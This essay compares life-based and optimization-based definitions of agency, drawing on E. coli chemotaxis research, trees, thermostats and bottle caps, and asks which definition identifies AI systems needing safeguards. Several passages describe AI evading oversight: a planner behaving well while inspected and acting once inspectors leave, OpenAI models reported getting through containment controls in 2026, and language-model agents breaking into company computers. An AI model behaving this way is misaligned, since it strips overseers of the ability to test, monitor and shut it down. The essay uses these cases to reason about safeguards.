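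## Whether bacteria, trees and thermostats show that a criterion admits too much

Bacteria have limited needs and no plans, and they multiply until something stops them. Theorists who base agency on life count bacteria as agents, and critics think this admits too much. Whether the critics are right depends on what a bacterium does when it looks for food, and on whether a criterion based on optimization does any better with objects such as balls and bottle caps.

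### How *E. coli* finds sugar

*E. coli* moves in runs, when it swims roughly straight, and tumbles, when it turns on the spot until it faces a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports that an average run lasts one second and covers 35 micrometres, an average tumble lasts a tenth of a second, and swimming speeds range from 20 to 60 micrometres a second. A tumble turns the cell by 68° on average in a thin liquid. Collisions with water molecules also turn it during runs, by as much as 90° in ten seconds, so a cell swimming in the right direction would soon drift off course.

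The cell does better than chance by comparing current sugar levels with recent ones. When receptors on its surface bind the attractant, they suppress an enzyme that produces the signal for tumbling, so a rise in sugar means a longer run. With this response alone, a cell in a rich patch would hardly tumble, whichever way it was going. Slower enzymes prevent this by adding or removing chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the receptors until the tumbling signal returns to its usual strength. The tags lag a few seconds behind the concentration outside, and *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes them as the cell's short-term memory. Once the concentration stops changing, the cell tumbles at its normal rate again, however much sugar there is. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* calls this "perfect adaptation". It lets the same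 mechanism work in both poor and rich water.

Runs up the gradient last longer than runs down it, but progress is slow. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, tracked cells in gradients of different steepness. Their measurements give an average advance of about 0.43 micrometres a second in the shallowest one, where the concentration varied over a length of about a centimetre. At that rate a cell needs almost 40 minutes to advance a millimetre, which it could cover in under a minute by swimming straight. To know before each tumble whether the concentration was rising, a cell would need about one bit of information per second. In shallow gradients it gets roughly a hundredth of that, yet the cells climbed at about 66% of the highest speed that so little information allows. (These bits measure what the cell learns about its surroundings, not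 how small a target it hits.)

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that in shallow gradients an *E. coli* cell captures at most about a hundredth of the information it physically could, because its own signalling is noisy. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) suggests that this loss may matter less than it seems, because under some conditions noise in the input does not affect the cell's drift up the gradient.

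### Whether the cell steers by its own needs

*E. coli* seems to meet a life-based criterion easily, because it builds its own membrane, powers its own flagella, and reaches food that keeps it alive. But the bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues count as an agent is specifically one performing "metabolic-dependent chemotaxis", which means that the state of its metabolism influences how it swims.

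For decades most biologists believed that *E. coli*'s movement towards chemicals did not depend on its metabolism. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) traces this belief to experiments that Julius Adler published in 1969. Adler found that the bacteria swam towards some chemicals they could not digest and ignored others that they digested readily. Some mutants lost their attraction to a chemical but could still digest it. The cells appeared to respond to whatever fitted their receptors, much as a person enjoys an artificial sweetener that provides no energy.

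This is a problem for the 2009 definition, which does not count regulation by a part that follows its own fixed rule. The pathway Adler described seems to be such a part, since it would work the same way in a starving cell as in a well-fed one. If *E. coli* had only that pathway, its swimming might not count as action. The life-based criterion would then admit less than its critics suppose, but it would exclude one of its defenders' favourite examples.

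Later experiments make this less likely. Adler had found no attraction to glycerol, but Igor Zhulin and colleagues observed it at similar concentrations. *E. coli* also swims towards oxygen only if it can use the oxygen. *Negative chemotaxis of Ligilactobacillus agilis BKN88 against gut-derived substances* names two receptors, Tsr and Aer, that *E. coli* uses to sense the state of its energy supply. Cells that have lost most of the usual signalling pathway still show limited chemotaxis.

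Egbert and colleagues built a simulation to test what a metabolism could do without any sensors. Each simulated cell contained a reaction that made more of its own catalyst, and the more catalyst a cell had, the more often it tumbled. Well-fed cells therefore tumbled in place while hungry ones kept swimming, so the cells gathered where there was food. When the researchers blocked the digestion of one food, the cells stopped approaching it but still approached another. The cells also avoided a poison that interfered with the reaction, though they had no sensor for it. The model shows that steering by metabolism is possible, but it doesn't show that real bacteria steer this way.

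In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) says the evidence suggests that *E. coli* steers by its surroundings and its metabolism at once. In his simulations, cells that responded only to their surroundings died in some situations they could have survived, as did cells that responded only to their metabolism. Cells that switched between the two survived in more situations.

*E. coli* therefore probably qualifies as an agent, though perhaps not in everything it does. The 2009 definition applies to one coupling at a time, so a cell could be acting as an agent when it swims towards oxygen and doing something closer to a reflex when it swims towards a chemical it cannot digest. This is enough to support the critics' objection, which requires only that some harmless bacteria qualify.

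### The charge and three replies

Safety writers want safeguards for dangerous machines, such as tests before release, monitoring afterwards and a reliable way to shut them down. The objection is that if bacteria are agents, being an agent is not reason enough to apply these safeguards, so the term "agent" cannot identify what needs them. This objection concerns only whether agency is sufficient for danger.

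Almost everything that a life-based criterion picked out would be a microbe, because bacteria far outnumber animals. A few false alarms would not matter much, since a smoke alarm is useful even if burnt toast sometimes sets it off, but with this criterion almost all the alarms would be false.

One reply is that agency comes in degrees. A defender could build such a scale from Barandiaran and colleagues' discussion of space and time. *E. coli* senses only a series of rising and falling concentrations and cannot detect that it is moving through space. Honeybees may find their way back to the hive by matching what they see to a remembered sequence of views. Birds and mammals can also use distances, and humans can represent space and time with symbols. The defender could then place *E. coli* near the bottom of the scale and reserve safeguards for the top.

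That would remove most of the false alarms, but self-maintenance would no longer distinguish the cases, since the bacterium, the bee and the human being all maintain themselves. Systems higher on the scale take more account of things beyond the present moment and place. A machine could do this very well without maintaining itself, but a life-based scale would exclude it.

Safety researchers don't have a finished scale to use instead. John Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast (*Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022) that *E. coli* intuitively seems to be "doing agenty stuff", but that detailed models of its chemistry are as hard to interpret as the inside of a neural network.

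Another reply is that Barandiaran and colleagues meant the concept as a starting point for cognitive science, not as a way to sort hazards. They wanted researchers to be able to work up from the simplest behaviour to human beings without first settling what a representation or a conscious being is, so the concept had to include bacteria. Anyone who gives this reply concedes that the concept admits too much to sort hazards. Hossaini cannot give it, because he wants to identify dangerous machines by their energy use.

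The remaining reply is that bacteria are dangerous, so perhaps counting them as agents is not a false alarm. The bacteria that cause plague and cholera have killed millions of people, and laboratories that handle such organisms use sealed cabinets, filters and disinfectant.

But these precautions work because of physical facts about the cell. A filter with small enough pores stops cholera bacteria even if the laboratory publishes a full description of it. Publishing the description would be a mistake with a planner, which could read it and look for a way around the filter. A planner might also behave well during an inspection and wait for the inspectors to leave. It therefore calls for precautions that would not help contain cholera, such as surprise checks, tests that it can't tell from real use, and an off switch that it can't reach.

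Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) makes a similar comparison between an asteroid and a tiger. People who see an asteroid coming early enough could deflect it with a can of black paint, and the asteroid would do nothing to counteract this. A tiger will follow someone who runs and wait under the tree they climb, but it will also eat poisoned meat. A bacterium corrects its course, unlike an asteroid, but it cannot wait for a guard to go home. In 2026, OpenAI's models found ways through the controls that were supposed to contain them.

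Bacterial populations get past some countermeasures by evolving resistance to drugs. But Yudkowsky points out that evolution works through actual trials rather than predictions of their results. Selection cannot prepare bacteria for a drug they have never encountered, except by accident. A resistant strain also cannot hide its resistance until doctors have used up the alternatives. Doctors can therefore combine drugs and keep the number of bacteria low without worrying that the bacteria will learn of the plan.

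A life-based criterion is a poor guide even to containment. Both the bacteria in yoghurt and those that cause cholera meet it. Viruses don't, at least according to Soto and Sonnenschein, but dangerous viruses need much the same containment as dangerous bacteria.

### Balls, trees, thermostats and bottle caps

Optimization-based criteria also admit things that nobody fears. A ball in a valley meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and returns there after a push. Dovetail accepts this result. But "optimizer" then no longer picks out the systems that need safeguards, and critics make the same objection to "agent" when it includes bacteria.

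Flint also argues that optimization comes in degrees. A fence across the slope stops the ball, but a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence. This argument works better than the corresponding one for bacteria, because Flint's scale measures the ability to overcome obstacles. That ability makes a system count as an optimizer and is also a large part of what makes it hard to stop. A life-based scale needs another property to separate the bacterium from the human being.

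Trees are harder to exclude. A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or sapling, and many trees sprout a new trunk if cut down at the base. In 2020, Flint thought no machine could recover from comparable damage. He counts the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. Barandiaran counts plants as agents, so the tree is a false alarm for both criteria. Requiring a separate part that does the steering would exclude trees, which have none, but it might also exclude a group of AI agents with no central controller, which could do far more harm.

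A thermostat brings a room back to the set temperature after someone opens a window, so it qualifies as a weak optimizer. A life-based criterion excludes it because its existence does not depend on the room's temperature. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes it too, but only by a rule that also excludes frozen AI systems, which can still do harm.

Filan points out in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap on, so a definition that compares the world with and without a system may count the cap as optimizing for water in the bottle. He thinks the cap is only a rigid object made by somebody who wanted the water to stay there. Flint's definition excludes the cap because it requires the target states to be a small part of the states from which the system can reach them, and the cap doesn't bring back water that is already outside.

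This exclusion creates a problem with systems whose goal is to keep things as they are. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain vase should never break. Nobody can unbreak a vase, so the AI can succeed only from states where the vase is still whole. On a simple reading of Flint's definition, the AI is therefore no more an optimizer than the cap, even though it might lock the family out of the house to protect the vase. Describing the states in more detail solves the problem. If a vase with a football flying towards it counts as a different state from a vase with nothing near it, then the AI moves the world from the first state to the second by catching the ball. A reader of Filan's essay made a similar point by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap that could manufacture whatever it needed to stay on the bottle, and so would succeed in many more circumstances than an ordinary cap.

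A criterion can also admit a system because of how an analyst describes it. If someone heats one end of a metal bar, the temperature then evens out along its length. An analyst who records only temperatures will see many uneven starting patterns lead to a single even one, as in an optimizing system. But if the analyst counts the possible arrangements of the atoms' energy, nearly all of them correspond to an even temperature. The target is then no longer a small share of the possible states, so the bar does not qualify as an optimizing system.

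Filan's other example is his liver. Without it he could not earn money, so his bank balance would be much lower, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimizer of his bank balance. Flint avoids the question by treating the person and the economy together as the optimizing system. He compares asking which part does the optimizing to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This answer is reasonable but less helpful to someone who needs to know which part to remove to stop a harmful system.

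Filan wanted a definition that people could apply by reading a program's code, without running it. He worried that a controller trained to get a high reward might itself be optimizing for something that had only matched the reward so far. Running the controller to find out could be dangerous. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

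### Filters for trivial cases

A safety writer could keep a broad definition of optimization and add a filter to remove balls and thermostats. The obvious filter is optimization power, measured in bits. A bacterium scores low on this measure. Mattingly and colleagues' 2021 measurements imply that unguided cells would typically drift about 1.1 millimetres either way in an hour, just by running and tumbling at random. A cell that climbs their shallowest gradient at the average rate gets somewhat further:

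```
advance in an hour       = 0.43 µm/s × 3,600 s ≈ 1,550 µm
typical random spread    = √(2 × 182 µm²/s × 3,600 s) ≈ 1,145 µm
unguided cells that get at least as far ≈ 9%
optimization             = −log2(0.09) ≈ 3.5 bits
```

Suppose a chess engine beats an opponent whom random legal moves would beat only once in a million games. Its win counts as about 20 bits, so a threshold of 10 bits would separate it from the bacterium. But the thermostat would eventually pass that threshold too. If an unheated room is equally likely to be in any of 30 one-degree bands, holding it in the right band counts as 4.9 bits. Doing this at 24 separate readings counts as about 118 bits, if the unheated room's temperatures at those readings would have been independent. Real temperatures change too slowly to be independent, but a thermostat that runs for long enough will still exceed the chess engine's total.

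The ball's score depends on what the analyst assumes would have happened otherwise. If the ball could have ended up on any of a million spots, reaching the lowest one counts as 20 bits. If the default is whatever gravity does, the same result counts as zero bits. If the default is a random arrangement of the same atoms, a full-grown tree scores far more than the chess engine. Power alone is therefore a poor way to rank hazards.

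Breadth of ability is a better filter. Yudkowsky notes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but that a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. He groups Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, with the bee and the beaver. Kasparov could have won easily if the rules had let him kick the computer off the table. Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of moves a second, but it could not model or prevent a kick. Getting better at chess does not give a chess engine any way to protect its power cable.

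The bacterium also fails this filter, although it can look more versatile than the engine. Egbert and colleagues mention that *E. coli* responds to about 50 attractants and repellents using only five types of sensor. But it responds to all of them by changing how often it tumbles, and it has very few other kinds of action. It can't break down a barrier or recruit help. There is no agreed way to count domains, and an engine that played both chess and Go might cover one domain or two. A practical test is to change the problem so that the usual methods fail, and see whether the system finds another. Requiring breadth is still risky, because it would exclude a program that could only break into hospital networks.

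Requiring planning also excludes the ball, the tree, the thermostat and the bacterium. *E. coli* compares the present with a few seconds ago, but it does not compare possible futures. The chess engine does plan, but it can foresee only events in the game, such as an attack on its queen, and not a technician coming to shut it down. A system needs both breadth and planning to anticipate the people who are trying to stop it. Planning is hard to detect because a system may have learned habits that produce the same results in familiar situations, and the difference may show only in new ones.

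Retargetability excludes the ball. It also excludes the tree, because giving a tree a new form means changing the genes in all its cells. It includes the thermostat, which anyone can retarget by turning the dial, and the chess engine, which would play to lose if the sign of its scoring were changed. The bacterium is in between. Adler's mutants show that a small genetic change can remove one of its targets, but giving it a completely new one may require a new receptor.

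Failing the retargetability filter also does not make a system safe. A capable machine with a harmful goal would be more dangerous if nobody could change that goal. Retargetability can help an owner correct a system, as well as help a thief misuse it. It is useful for choosing safeguards, but it should not be used to decide whether a system needs any.

### Seven systems compared

The table adds three cases to those above. The computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines using a fixed set of methods. The self-funding agent is a capable AI system that pays its own running costs, and the firm is an ordinary company. A case is "disputed" if the wider version could include it but a strict life-based theorist, who ties agency to metabolism, would reject it.

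| System | Life-based criterion | Optimization-based criterion | Persists unattended | Spreads | Finds unforeseen routes | Anticipates countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Agent | Weak optimizer | Yes | Yes | Only as an evolving population | No |
| Computer worm | Not an agent | Weak optimizer | While other people's machines run | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Weak optimizer | Until it wears out | No | No | No |
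| Chess engine | Not an agent | Strong optimizer | No | No | On the board | On the board |
| Language-model agent | Not an agent | Strong optimizer | No | When instructed, in tests | Yes | It can |
| Self-funding AI agent | Disputed | Strong optimizer | While it earns enough | If it can launch copies | Yes | It can |
| Firm | Disputed | Strong optimizer | Yes, through its staff | By opening branches | Yes | Yes |

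"It can" refers to an ability, whether or not the system habitually uses it. A language model that reads about a monitoring system can work out how the monitor might respond, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. The worm fails the life-based criterion because its copies stay intact on a disk whether or not they run, and people maintain the machines. It counts as a weak optimizer because it tends to reinfect machines that people have cleaned but not repaired.

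Counting a criterion's mistakes requires a standard for which systems it should include. Suppose a system needs the precautions suited to a planner if, outside a game, it can find unforeseen routes to a goal and anticipate countermeasures. The language-model agent, the self-funding agent and the firm meet this standard. Each of these three that a criterion excludes is a miss, and any other system it includes is a false alarm. A broader standard would also cover things that spread unattended and do damage, adding the worm and, if it is a pathogen, the bacterium.

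| Criterion | Misses, planners only | False alarms, planners only | Misses, broader standard | False alarms, broader standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-based, strict | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Life-based, wider | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Optimization-based, no filter | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Optimization-based, with breadth and planning | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The numbers depend on which cases are chosen, so they are not error rates. Adding ten kinds of harmless bacteria would give both life-based versions ten more false alarms, and adding ten household appliances with thermostats would give the unfiltered optimization-based criterion ten more. The misses are more informative, because even the wider life-based version leaves out the language-model agent, the kind of system that broke into real companies' computers in 2026.

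The filtered criterion's perfect score on planners is limited evidence in its favor, because its filters largely repeat the standard. Breadth is close to the ability to find unforeseen routes, and planning is close to the ability to anticipate countermeasures. The filters also exclude the pathogen and the worm, which the broader standard includes, because neither has to plan in order to spread. A separate test for unattended spread would catch both without requiring anyone to decide whether either is an agent.
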